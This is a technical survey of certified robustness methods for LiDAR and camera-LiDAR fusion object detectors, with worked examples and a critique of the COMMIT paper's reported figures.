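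This excludes spoofing, an important attack on LiDAR in which someone fires laser pulses at the sensor so that it records returns from surfaces that do not exist. Interference can also make genuine returns disappear. If a false return replaces a genuine one, the number of points stays the same, but the point may move several metres along its beam and use up the whole allowance on its own.

### Setting σ for a street scan

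Because of the sampling ceiling, certifying a radius of 0.5 metres at α = 0.001 requires σ to be at least 0.13 metres with 100,000 noisy copies and at least 0.33 metres with 100. With the larger sample, 0.25 and 0.5 metres are reasonable candidates. The base model must give the same answer on at least 97.7% of copies at σ = 0.25 and at least 84.1% at σ = 0.5.

A comparison of candidate noise levels should use held-out street scans and report results by object class and number of points. An average over all objects can hide a failure on pedestrians or distant cars, because nearby cars are easier to recognize under noise. The comparison should also include voxel size, since the best σ for a detector with 20-centimetre voxels may differ from the best σ for one with 5-centimetre voxels.

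The noise level can differ by direction. Engineers could set σ to 0.25 metres horizontally and 0.05 metres vertically, which would keep nearly all road points within 15 centimetres of the road. The certificate then divides each horizontal movement by 0.25 and each vertical movement by 0.05 before squaring and adding the results. At the same vote share, an attacker therefore needs only a fifth as much vertical movement as horizontal movement to leave the certified region.

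### From a radius to a number of altered points

Many attacks on point clouds change a few points by a large amount, so researchers often want to know how many points an attacker can alter. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, convert a certified radius γ into such a number with the formula

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\gamma^2}{\eta^2} \right\rfloor$$

where η is an upper limit on the distance between any two points in the permitted space, and the brackets mean rounding down. The reasoning is short. A modified point can move by at most η, so k modified points produce a change with an ℓ2 norm of at most η√k. The certificate covers all such changes if η√k does not exceed γ.

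For ModelNet40, Zhang and colleagues set η to 2√3 (about 3.46), the diagonal of a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Certifying even one modified point requires a radius of 3.46. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest possible radius is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.5, so the formula returns zero at both noise levels, however robust the model is. Even a unanimous vote would certify one point only if σ were at least 0.91, which is almost the radius of the sphere that contains the object.

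Tightening the limit so that every altered point must stay inside the unit sphere hardly helps, because η falls to 2 and a single altered point still requires a radius of 2. In a street scan 100 metres across, one altered point would require a radius of 100 metres.

If the radius is 0.5 metres and each point can move at most 10 centimetres, the same formula certifies 25 modified points. Gaussian smoothing therefore suits small movements, but no realistic σ makes it suitable for points that can move any distance.

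### PointGuard

PointGuard uses random subsets of the point cloud instead of added noise. It classifies many subsets of k points each and takes a majority vote. If an attacker has altered only a few points, most subsets contain none of them.

Suppose a cloud has 2,048 points, an attacker modifies 30 of them, and each subset has 16 points. About 79% of subsets then contain no modified point. In the worst case, the other 21% all switch from the leading class to the runner-up. If the runner-up already had all the votes that didn't go to the leading class, the leading class needs more than about 71% of the original vote to stay ahead. It needs about 63% if the attacker adds 30 points instead, and about 61% if the attacker deletes 30. Liu and colleagues proved that these conditions are tight when nothing else is known about the classifier.

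As with Gaussian smoothing, the base model has to be trained on the kind of inputs it will receive. A classifier trained on full clouds does badly on 16 points, so Liu and colleagues trained on random subsets, which substantially improved certified accuracy. Using smaller subsets lowers accuracy on unmodified clouds but lets the smoothed classifier tolerate more modified points. At k = 16, the certificate covers at most about 86 modified points out of 2,048, even when the vote is unanimous.

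Liu and colleagues used PointNet with 10,000 subsets per cloud and an α of 0.0001, and correctly certified 69.7% of ModelNet40 test clouds against 30 modified points. Gaussian smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified none, because under the conversion formula 30 points would require a radius of about 19. This result is weak evidence of how Gaussian smoothing performs against small movements.

Certified accuracy was 73.4% for 50 deleted points, 64.3% for 100 and 53.5% for 150. Liu and colleagues compared these figures with DUP-Net, an empirical defence that removes outlying points. DUP-Net's accuracy under one deletion attack was 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7%. The certified figures are only about three or four points lower, even though they hold for every possible deletion.

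PointGuard covers both false and missing LiDAR returns, but only if a system has already isolated the points of a single object. It would not work on a whole scan. If a car accounts for 500 of 100,000 points, a random subset of 16 contains an average of 0.08 points from the car, so nearly every subset would contain none. Larger subsets would contain more of the car's points, but also more of the attacker's.

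### PointCert

PointCert divides the cloud into separate groups instead of drawing overlapping subsets. A hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random, converts each point's coordinates into a group number. The base model classifies each non-empty group, and the class with the most votes wins. The same cloud always produces the same groups, so the certificate involves no sampling and has no failure probability.

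An added or deleted point affects one group. A modified point can affect two, because its new coordinates may place it in a different group. Apart from a possible one-vote adjustment for ties, the number of altered points that the method can certify is

$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{M_A - M_B}{2\tau} \right\rfloor$$

where M_A and M_B are the votes for the leading class and the runner-up. Here τ is not a threshold but the number of groups that one altered point can affect, which is 1 for additions and deletions and 2 for modifications. If 301 groups return "car" and 60 return "truck", the answer is safe against 120 added points or 60 modified ones.

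Zhang and colleagues split each 10,000-point ModelNet40 cloud into 400 groups of about 25 points and trained the base model on such groups. They certified correct predictions for 79% of test clouds when an attacker could add, delete or modify up to 50 points in any combination. Classifying a cloud took less than 0.51 seconds.

In the same comparison, PointGuard and Gaussian smoothing both had 0% certified accuracy at 50 altered points. PointGuard's result depends heavily on the subset size. Zhang and colleagues used subsets of 256 points so that its accuracy without an attack would be close to PointCert's. With 50 altered points among 10,000, about 72% of these subsets contain at least one altered point, so no vote could be certified. PointGuard would tolerate more altered points with much smaller subsets, but Zhang and colleagues found that its accuracy without an attack then fell well below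 PointCert's.

Against spoofing, PointCert has the same main limitation as PointGuard. It can protect the label of a cropped object, but if a full street scan were divided into 400 groups, each group would contain only about one point from a 500-point car. Neither method prevents false returns from creating a new object in an empty part of the road, because there is no existing label to protect. A distant object with 31 genuine points is also vulnerable if an attacker can add 60.

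PointCert's weakness is also the opposite of Gaussian smoothing's, since it cannot certify a small movement of every point. Moving each point by a millimetre changes its coordinates and usually its group. The certificate then counts all 10,000 points as modified, far more than the 100 it could cover even with a unanimous vote. Gaussian smoothing measures the same change by its ℓ2 norm, which is only 0.1 metres.

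### Noise on the transformation

Rotating an object moves nearly all its points, but a single angle describes a rotation about a fixed axis. Transformation-specific smoothing adds Gaussian noise to that angle instead of to the points. TPC (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) applies this idea to point clouds.

Suppose a system rotates a scanned object about the vertical axis by random angles with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the base model returns "car" for 99% of the rotated copies. If an attacker rotates the object first, that angle adds to the random one, so the ordinary formula gives a certified rotation of 10 × 2.33, or about 23 degrees. The result is the same for 30 points as for 30,000, because the noise has only one dimension. Transformations whose parameters do not add in this way, such as tapering an object towards one end, need a more complicated proof.

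Fischer and colleagues used a related method with their ShapeNet networks. They labelled 69% of points correctly with a guarantee against 3D rotations.

Transformation-specific smoothing certifies robustness only to the transformations covered by its proof. If an attacker rotates a car by 5 degrees and also adds one false return, the resulting point cloud is outside the certified set, so the method does not protect against spoofing. It is more relevant when a sensor has tilted slightly on its mount or a vehicle is seen from an unfamiliar angle.

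### Verifying the network without sampling

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) proved robustness to transformations without adding noise. Its system, 3DCertify, calculates upper and lower bounds on each point's coordinates over a range of angles, then carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. The proof succeeds if every output within the final bounds gives the correct class. The certificate applies to the trained network itself, so a vehicle would not have to take a vote over noisy copies of each scan.

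For rotations about the vertical axis of up to 60 degrees in either direction, 3DCertify certified 95.7% of the ModelNet40 objects that the network classified correctly. To keep the bounds tight, Lorenz and colleagues divided the range into 2-degree steps and verified each one separately. This takes much more computation when an object can rotate about several axes, because the number of combinations multiplies. With three axes and a limit of 5 degrees, 3DCertify certified 58.7% of the correctly classified objects. Such guarantees are needed even for small rotations. Lorenz and colleagues cite an attack with a 95% success rate that used 3D rotations of no more than 2.81 degrees.

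Those results are for 100 test objects with only 64 points each. Larger clouds are harder to certify because PointNet takes the maximum of each feature over all points, and the bounds on that maximum loosen as the number of points grows. For rotations of up to 3 degrees, verified in a single step, 3DCertify certified 93.5% of correctly classified objects with 64 points but only 37.1% with 1,024.

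Lorenz and colleagues also certified networks against independent movements of every point. They let each coordinate change by up to 0.01. On a car, that would be about 2.5 centimetres, which is similar to a LiDAR sensor's range error. A normally trained network had no certificates. After training designed to keep the bounds tight, a network for clouds of 2,048 points classified 77.4% of objects correctly, and 3DCertify certified 94.9% of those, or about 73% of all objects.

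This is a strong result compared with Gaussian smoothing. If all 2,048 points move by 0.01 in each coordinate, the ℓ2 norm of the change is 0.78. At σ = 0.25, certifying that radius would require the base model to return the same class on more than 99.9% of noisy copies. However, 3DCertify depends on the network's internal structure. Lorenz and colleagues had to leave out PointNet's T-Nets, small subnetworks that realign the input and improve accuracy, because the available verification methods could not bound them efficiently. The certificate also does not cover added or deleted points, so it does not apply to most spoofing attacks.

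### Invariance-aware certificates

A model is invariant to a change if the change never affects its output. For example, a classifier that first centres every cloud at the origin gives the same output wherever the object is. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses this property to extend Gaussian certificates without increasing the noise level.

If the base model is invariant to shifts and rotations, the smoothed model provably is too when the Gaussian noise has the same σ in every direction. Shifting or rotating the cloud before adding this noise gives the same distribution as doing so afterward. An altered cloud must therefore receive the same label if a shift or rotation can bring it back inside the certified ball.

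For shifts, we subtract the average movement of all the points from each point's movement, and compare the ℓ2 norm of what remains with the ordinary radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If a cropped car with 500 points moves forward by one metre, the ℓ2 norm of the movement is about 22 metres before the subtraction and zero after it. Schuchardt and Günnemann proved that no better certificate is possible using only p_A and invariance to shifts.

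For rotations, the method rotates the altered cloud to match the original as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. The ModelNet40 experiments combined rotations with random changes of norm 0.1, at σ = 0.1. The plain certificate covered almost no examples once the rotation reached 2 degrees. The average cloud in this test had an ℓ2 norm of 19.17, so rotating it by 2 degrees can change it by up to 0.67, about twice the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies allow at this σ. With the invariance-aware certificate, the certified share stayed nearly constant up to 10 degrees, the largest rotation tested.

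Schuchardt and Günnemann also derived a stronger certificate for rotations, based on the worst case among invariant classifiers only. In one artificial example with σ = 0.5, it raised the certified change from 0.4 to 0.73. The gain appears mainly when a cloud's norm is small compared with σ. In the rotation experiments on real datasets, the stronger certificate did not certify any additional examples, so the simpler calculation is enough in practice.

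These certificates do not help against spoofing, because the number of points must stay the same. They also need care in a detector, because shifting the whole scene by one metre should shift the detector's boxes by one metre, whereas a classifier's label should stay the same. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore define robustness for such tasks by undoing the shift or rotation in the output before measuring how much the prediction has changed. Median smoothing treats each coordinate separately, so it does not in general preserve rotations. Centre smoothing, which returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, preserves both shifts and rotations when the outputs are positions in space.

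Even then, the extra guarantee applies only when everything in the scan moves together. If one car drives forward while the road and the other vehicles stay still, no single shift or rotation restores the original scan. Subtracting the average movement barely reduces the ℓ2 norm, because only 500 of the 100,000 points are on the car.

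## Setting separate noise levels for camera and LiDAR

If a fusion detector uses the same noise level for both sensors, σ = 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range for a pixel but 25 centimetres for a LiDAR coordinate, and there is no reason to expect these disturbances to be equally harmful. Engineers can instead set separate noise levels, σ_x for the image and σ_p for the point cloud.

### The guarantee for two sensors

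Theorem 1 assumes the same σ for every input coordinate, and a change of units can satisfy this assumption. Multiplying the noisy LiDAR coordinates by σ_x/σ_p gives their noise a standard deviation of σ_x, the same as the pixel noise. The base model's first step then divides the LiDAR coordinates by the same factor, so the detector receives the same inputs as before and its votes do not change.

Let δ_x be the change to the image and δ_p the change to the point cloud. In the new units, the point-cloud change has a norm of (σ_x/σ_p)‖δ_p‖₂. Putting this into the theorem and dividing by σ_x² gives the condition for the answer to stay the same:

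$$\frac{\|\delta_x\|_2^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{\|\delta_p\|_2^2}{\sigma_p^2} < \Phi^{-1}(p_A)^2$$

Huang and colleagues use this rescaling in their proof for COMMIT. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) had already proved a theorem for Gaussian noise with a different variance in each dimension. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also divides each coordinate's change by that coordinate's σ.

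Suppose p_A = 0.99 and σ_x = 0.25. An attacker who alters only the image must make a change of at least 0.58 to escape the certificate. For an attacker who alters only the point cloud, the limit is 0.58 metres at σ_p = 0.25 and 0.12 metres at σ_p = 0.05. (In practice, lighter LiDAR noise would usually raise p_A and recover some of the difference.)

The certificate limits the combined change to the image and the point cloud. At σ_p = 0.25, if the image changes by 0.5, the certificate covers point-cloud changes only up to 0.30 metres. An image change of 0.5 and a point-cloud change of 0.5 metres are each certified alone, but not together.

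Certifying each sensor separately therefore does not guarantee that both certificates hold at once. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models that take text and images together as input. The worst-case region for the pair is generally not a combination of the worst-case regions for each input, so an attacker can stay within both separate limits and still change the model's answer.

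Converting the condition to a single ℓ2 radius also understates the certified limit for the image. The largest ball inside the certified set has a radius of Φ⁻¹(p_A) times the smaller noise level. With σ_p = 0.05, this is 0.12, a fifth of the limit for image perturbations alone. The single radius also mixes brightness with metres, so a report should give the separate camera and LiDAR limits and the formula that combines them.

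*ANCER* (2021) compares certified regions by volume and chooses the noise for each input to maximize it. Volume is a poor guide for a fusion detector because it depends more on the input with more values. A scan of 100,000 points has 300,000 coordinates, while the images in COMMIT have 16,704 values. At the same p_A, raising the LiDAR noise σ_p by 1% would therefore offset a 16% cut in the camera noise σ_x.

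### Moving a car in both sensors

COMMIT uses the two-sensor guarantee to certify models against semantic transformations, in which the car ahead rotates or appears at a different distance. One parameter z (the angle or the distance) changes the image and the point cloud together, and the attacker may choose any z in a given range. Moving a car by a metre changes the input far too much for one ℓ2 certificate to cover, so COMMIT divides the range into small cells and certifies them one at a time.

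For each cell, the method obtains the image and the point cloud at both ends. The gap M_x is the largest distance between any image in the cell and the image at the grid position that represents it, and M_p is the same for the point cloud. Median smoothing then limits how far the detector's output can move within the cell. We can combine the gaps into one ratio:

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{M_x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{M_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}}$$

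Anywhere in the cell, the median output lies between the Φ(−u) and Φ(u) percentiles of the output at the grid position. The certificate for the whole range uses the worst cell.

Suppose M_x = 0.25 at σ_x = 0.25, and M_p = 0.125 metres at σ_p = 0.25. The ratios are 1 and 0.5, so u = 1.12 and the 13th percentile replaces the median. If the detector gives the car a confidence above 0.8 on at least 87% of noisy copies at every grid position, the median confidence stays above 0.8 at every angle in the range. Sampling makes the requirement stricter. With 1,000 copies per position and a 5% failure probability shared among 600 cells, COMMIT would need to use about the 93rd lowest output, roughly the 9th percentile.

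The theorem defines M_x and M_p separately, so the nearest grid position for the image could differ from the nearest one for the point cloud, but the proof requires a single position that is close for both. COMMIT's algorithm meets this requirement because it samples both sensors at the left end of each cell.

### Finer grids and lighter noise

If both gaps shrink in proportion to cell width, an engineer can use smaller cells to get a tighter certificate or to add less noise. Halving the cell width in the example while keeping the same noise levels gives u = 0.56, so the certificate uses the 29th percentile instead of the 13th. Alternatively, the engineer can also halve σ_x and σ_p, which keeps the certificate at the 13th percentile but gives the detector much clearer inputs. Either choice doubles the number of cells and so requires more computation.

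If a car with 500 LiDAR points moves away in steps of one centimetre, and all its points move together, M_p is about 0.22 metres. The LiDAR ratio is then 0.45 at σ_p = 0.5 metres and 4.5 at σ_p = 0.05 metres. The second ratio is too high, because 1,000 copies shared among hundreds of cells cannot certify anything with u above about 2.35. Steps of one millimetre bring the ratio at σ_p = 0.05 metres down to 0.45, but they require ten times as many cells.

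COMMIT uses 600 cells for rotation, so one scenario already takes 600,000 runs of the detector, which would take more than eight hours at 50 milliseconds per run. Certifying rotation and distance together on a full grid would need 300,000 cells and 300 million runs.

Huang and colleagues intend this work for testing before deployment, when a simulator can produce the sensor data for every angle. A vehicle on the road would only need to calculate the median over noisy copies of each frame. It could not compute the same certificate for a new scene without the data both sensors would record if the other car turned.

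### LiDAR points that appear or vanish

The gap M_p may not shrink as the grid gets finer. When a car turns slightly, a beam that hit its edge can miss it and hit a wall ten metres behind, which moves that return by ten metres however small the turn. At σ_p = 0.25, the ratio for the cell is then at least 40, and no certificate is possible. A finer grid confines the jump to a narrower cell, but certification still fails in that cell and therefore for the whole range.

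If the beam passes the car and hits nothing, the scan loses a point, and the ℓ2 distance between the two scans is undefined.

Huang and colleagues treat the number of points as fixed and do not explain how they pair the points of two scans. They obtain certificates for detectors that use LiDAR, so the gaps they calculated must have been small. If they moved the car's points as a rigid body, the certificates cover that idealized motion and not what a real sensor would record.

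Their proof also assumes that each cell of the partition can be made small enough that no two images or scans taken within it differ by more than those taken at its ends. They acknowledge that this is hard to prove and check it with plots of randomly chosen pairs of images from six locations. The plots contain no point-cloud distances, although the assumption is most likely to fail for LiDAR. For example, a beam might hit a wing mirror only in the middle of a cell, so that the scans at both ends match each other but not the scan between them.

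Images can have a milder version of this problem. If a renderer gives every pixel the colour of a single surface, pixels at the edge of a moving car change colour all at once. A change from black to white in one pixel has a norm of 1.73, no matter how fine the grid is. Blending colours within each pixel avoids this, because the pixel then changes gradually as the edge crosses it.

### Certifying the overlap of 3D boxes

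Median smoothing gives a lower and an upper bound for each of the seven numbers that describe a 3D box. For an axis-aligned 2D box, checking every combination of bounds is enough to find the lowest IoU. A box that can rotate needs another method, because the angle that gives the lowest IoU may lie between its two bounds.

Huang and colleagues calculate the smallest possible intersection with the true box and the largest possible union, then divide the first by the second. The intersection is the smallest vertical overlap that the bounds allow, multiplied by an area on the ground. To find that area, they draw a convex outline around the smallest permitted box in every position and at every angle it could have. They assume that everything inside the outline but outside the true box is missing from the overlap, and subtract it from the area of the smallest box. The union is the volume of the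 true box plus that of the largest permitted box, minus a lower bound on their intersection.

This bound is valid but can be quite loose. Suppose a car is 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and the only uncertainty is an error of up to 20 centimetres forward or backward. The outline extends 20 centimetres past both ends of the car, and the method subtracts both strips, although a real box could stick out at only one end. It certifies an IoU of 0.82, while the true worst case is 0.90. The certified IoU falls to 0.5 at an error of 67 centimetres, while the true worst-case IoU reaches 0.5 at 1.33 metres.

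The median of a set of rotation angles measured from 0° to 360° can point the wrong way, because 1° and 359° are almost the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the sorted list. Measuring each angle relative to the car's approximate heading avoids this problem, as long as the reference heading stays the same for all noisy copies and all permitted changes.

### The CARLA experiments

Huang and colleagues built their test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They placed a car ahead of the vehicle at up to 15 locations in one simulated town, in three colours, with and without buildings and pedestrians, which gave 62 scenarios for each transformation. The transformations were rotating the car by up to 30° in either direction, divided into cells of 0.1°, and varying its distance from 10 to 15 metres, divided into cells of one centimetre. They used 1,000 noisy copies for each cell,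 at an overall confidence of 95%.

They certified five detectors:

- MonoCon, which uses only the camera;
- SECOND, which uses only LiDAR;
- CLOCs, which combines SECOND with a camera detector;
- FocalsConv and MVX-Net, which also use both sensors.

Huang and colleagues trained their models on 3,500 frames from the same simulated town. They trained one set with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 for rotation and another at σ = 0.5 for changes of distance, matching the smoothing noise in each case. The method allows a different σ for each sensor, but they always used the same σ for both, so the experiments give no direct evidence about the best ratio of σ_x to σ_p.

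They also tested the detectors under attack by trying 6,000 angles or 5,000 distances and keeping the worst result. The table shows the share of scenarios that each smoothed detector certified at a confidence of 0.8 or an IoU of 0.5.

| Detector | Confidence, rotation to 30° | IoU, rotation to 20° | IoU, rotation to 30° | Confidence, 10–15 m | IoU, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 75.8% | 0% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
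| SECOND | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 50.0% | 69.4% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | 99.7% | 0% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

Using both sensors does not guarantee a better certificate. CLOCs is the only detector with certified boxes over the widest ranges, but SECOND, which uses only LiDAR, has more certified boxes for rotations of up to 20°. FocalsConv has certified confidence in every rotation scenario but no certified boxes. Once the car can turn by 15°, none of its boxes has a measured IoU of at least 0.5 either, so the boxes are failing and not just uncertified.

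For MVX-Net, the problem is the certificate. Its smoothed boxes kept an IoU of at least 0.5 at every angle and distance tried in every scenario, but COMMIT certified none of them. Huang and colleagues call their certification tight in many cases, which is fair for the confidence scores under rotation but not for these boxes.

The effect of smoothing also depended on the rotation angle. For rotations of up to 20°, CLOCs kept its confidence above 0.8 in all scenarios without smoothing, but in only half of them with it. At 30°, it did so in 3.2% of scenarios without smoothing and 50.0% with it.

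### Low confidence beside accurate boxes

Under rotations of up to 10°, SECOND's smoothed boxes were accurate in every scenario, but its confidence fell below 0.8 in all of them. COMMIT still certified a confidence of at least 0.5 in every scenario, so the detector did find the car.

Excessive LiDAR noise is a plausible cause, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. SECOND works on voxels, and at this noise level nearly every point moves to a different voxel. This can destroy the pattern that produces a high score while leaving the median position of the car largely intact. Consistent with this explanation, the share of scenarios with a measured confidence of at least 0.5 fell from 100% to 58% at σ = 0.5.

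Noise cannot be the only cause of the loss, because the ordinary SECOND detector, run without smoothing, kept its confidence above 0.8 in only 19% of scenarios when the car could turn by 10°. A test at σ_p = 0.05 or 0.1 would show how much of the loss comes from the noise. Adding a camera helped considerably. CLOCs, which contains SECOND, certified a confidence of 0.8 in 89% of scenarios at 10°.

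### What happens with a finer grid or heavier noise

Huang and colleagues compared two grids on 15 scenarios, one with cells of 0.1° and one with a fixed total of 600 cells. When the range is 10° in either direction, the cells in the second grid are three times narrower. The finer grid changed only the result for FocalsConv at 20°, where the share of boxes with a certified IoU of 0.3 rose from 0% to 13%, or two scenarios.

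They took this to mean that the coarser grid was fine enough. It also suggests the gaps were small compared with the noise, so less noise might have given the same certificates with clearer inputs. They did not try the finer grid with less noise.

In another test, they repeated the rotation experiment at σ = 0.5. These are the certified shares for turns of up to 20°:

| Detector | Confidence, σ = 0.25 | Confidence, σ = 0.5 | IoU, σ = 0.25 | IoU, σ = 0.5 |
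|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 75.8% | 58.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 50.0% | 79.0% | 69.4% | 91.9% |
| FocalsConv | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Heavier noise hurt the camera-only and LiDAR-only detectors but helped CLOCs, which uses both sensors. Because σ_x and σ_p rose together, we cannot tell which produced the improvement.

### How far to trust the numbers

Several published figures cannot be right. For example, Huang and colleagues report a certified confidence of 99.71% for MVX-Net at 30°, but the model withstood the attack in only 93.55% of scenarios, and a valid guarantee cannot exceed the measured result. With 62 scenarios, the certified share must also be a multiple of 1/62, so 99.71% is impossible because the two highest values are 98.39% and 100%.

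SECOND's certified boxes are also in doubt. The main results certify all 62 scenarios for turns of up to 20°. The grid test uses 15 of those scenarios and evidently the same noise level, yet SECOND's certified share is 0% at every angle and IoU threshold. One of the two results must be wrong, which weakens the finding that LiDAR alone beats CLOCs at 20°.

At σ = 0.5, the certified share of CLOCs boxes with an IoU of at least 0.3 rises from 95% at 25° to 98% at 30°. The share cannot rise as the range widens, because a guarantee for the wider range also covers the narrower one. The smoothed and certified figures at 30° are identical to those for σ = 0.25, so a copying error is likely.

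The claims about fusion do not match the results either. The paper reports a gain of 25.19 points in certified confidence under rotation, but the difference between 100% and 75.81% is 24.19. In the abstract, fusion detectors are "at most 48.39% higher" than single-sensor ones, but at 25°, CLOCs certifies 67.74% of boxes and both single-sensor detectors certify none, a gap of 67.74 points.

Huang and colleagues also do not state the units in which they add noise, so the scale of the pixel values is uncertain. Detectors of this kind normally read LiDAR coordinates in metres. For the pixels, the only clue is in the *COMMIT Certifying Robust Supplementary Material*, where distances between images of the turning car range from 0 to about 6. These distances are plausible for pixel values between 0 and 1, but on a scale of 0 to 255 they would mean that the images barely changed.

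MonoCon's results add to the doubt. At σ = 0.5, its measured performance under attack is the same with and without smoothing in all 60 published comparisons. Copied entries or noise too weak to affect the network could explain this, but at σ = 0.25 the results with and without smoothing do differ.

The 95% confidence level may not hold for boxes. COMMIT divides the 5% failure probability among the cells, so a certificate for the confidence score should cover the whole range at once. But a box needs 14 bounds in each cell, two for each of its seven numbers, and the pseudocode does not divide the 5% among them. The probability that at least one bound fails could therefore be as high as 70%. Dividing the 5% among the 14 bounds as well would lower each bound only slightly, from about the 93rd lowest output to the 87th in the earlier example.

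A more serious inconsistency is that the same pseudocode passes a small error probability to a function that treats it as a confidence level. Taken literally, the function would return roughly the 170th lowest output, which is too high for a lower bound on the 13th percentile. This may be only a notation error, and the published results do not show whether it is.

Even with correct bounds, the 95% applies to each scenario separately. Among 62 scenarios, about three could have invalid certificates on average.

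Finally, the simulated scenes are easy. All five detectors had an average precision of 100% on the CARLA test frames, while MonoCon reaches 19% on real KITTI data. The supplement cites earlier research in which performance in CARLA matched that in the real world, but the gap between MonoCon's scores is a reason to repeat the experiment on recorded drives.

### MMCert and random subsets

The random subsets that PointGuard uses to cover added and deleted points also work for several sensors at once. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) randomly draws a fixed number of elements, such as pixels or 3D points, from each input and takes a majority vote over the predictions from many draws. Its certificate covers a limited number of modified, added or deleted elements in each input, however large each change is.

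Suppose an image and a depth map each have 100,000 elements, the method keeps 1,000 of each, and an attacker modifies 20 of each. About 82% of the draws contain no modified pixel, the same share contain no modified depth value, and 67% contain neither. If all other votes go to one rival class, the leading class needs about 83% of the original vote to be safe, compared with 68% if the attacker can modify only one sensor's data.

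Each sensor has its own subset size, which has a similar role to σ_x and σ_p. Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on road segmentation, using a camera image and a LiDAR depth image, and on recognizing emotions from video and sound. MMCert did better than randomized ablation, a subset method for single inputs that they extended to several inputs. They did not certify 3D boxes.

MMCert's certificate doesn't cover an attacker who slightly changes every pixel, while COMMIT's doesn't cover one who adds a single distant false LiDAR return. Using random subsets of the inputs, as MMCert does, can also remove information that a model needs to combine them. Delattre and colleagues tried a similar method on memes in which neither the text nor the image is unsafe alone, and it certified none of them at any subset size. Their own method combines Gaussian noise on the image with random changes to the text.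 In principle, a fusion detector could use their theorem with random deletion of LiDAR points, but their experiments cover only text with images and tabular data.

### Evidence from other fusion systems

Newer studies that do not certify robustness suggest that sensors can differ greatly in how much disturbance they tolerate. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, attacked five systems that combine a camera with radar. Moderate changes to the camera image severely reduced the accuracy of object detection and depth estimation. The radar attacks had smaller effects, especially on object detection. This result shows why the sensors need separate tests, but an engineer cannot use it to decide which σ to raise, because the study tested radar rather than LiDAR and there is no common scale for comparing the strength of the two kinds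 of attack.

Noise training can also change how much a detector relies on each input. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) combines a camera with V2X messages, in which other road users report the positions of objects. A model trained without added noise in these messages scored 0.02 on a detection scale from 0 to 1 when the messages were very noisy. Models trained with Gaussian noise stayed close to or above the camera-only result in most settings. The paper's explanation is that these models learned to give unreliable messages less weight.

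The same adaptation could make a smoothed detector's certificate misleading. If σ_p is very high, the detector may learn to ignore LiDAR. Its predictions will then be stable under any change to the point cloud, and the formula will give a large limit for δ_p, but the certificate alone would not show that the detector has stopped using the sensor that measures distance best.

### A procedure for σ_x and σ_p

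None of these published experiments varies the camera and LiDAR noise levels separately, so the following procedure relies on the theorem and on single-sensor results.

1. State the changes to cover, as a limit r_x for the image and r_p for the point cloud. For a semantic transformation, use the gaps M_x and M_p instead. Confirm the units of both inputs and whether the noise comes before any rescaling.
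2. For a transformation, compute the gaps on several grids before running the detector. If M_p stops shrinking, look for returns that jump, appear or vanish. More noise will not solve that problem at any realistic σ_p.
3. Add noise to one sensor at a time, with matching noise in training, and record where accuracy starts to fall. Report pedestrians and distant cars separately.
4. List several pairs of noise levels with a similar combined ratio u, and discard any pair for which u exceeds the sampling ceiling.
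5. Train one base model for each remaining pair, with σ_x on the images and σ_p on the point clouds.
6. Certify held-out scenes at the chosen limits, and compare confidence scores and boxes separately. Divide the failure probability among all the cells and all the bounds.
7. Run each candidate again with the LiDAR input removed, and then with the camera input removed. If the results hardly change, the detector has stopped using that sensor.
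8. Fix the best pair for all inputs, and certify a fresh test set that includes recorded drives.

To see how the fourth step works, suppose r_x = 0.25 and r_p = 0.1 metres. These pairs all give u close to 1, so each needs a top-class probability of about 84%, or the 16th and 84th percentiles for a box:

| σ_x | σ_p | Share of u² from the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.22 m | 79% |
| 0.35 | 0.14 m | 50% |
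| 0.50 | 0.12 m | 26% |

The top row is a good starting point for a detector that relies heavily on image detail. The bottom row is better for one that depends on small voxels, although even there the noise is wider than many voxels. Going further in either direction soon stops helping. However much noise the image receives, σ_p cannot fall below 0.1 metres at this ratio, because the point-cloud change alone would then use up the whole allowance. Lighter LiDAR noise than that requires a smaller r_p, a finer grid, or a higher u, which requires the detector to be more consistent.
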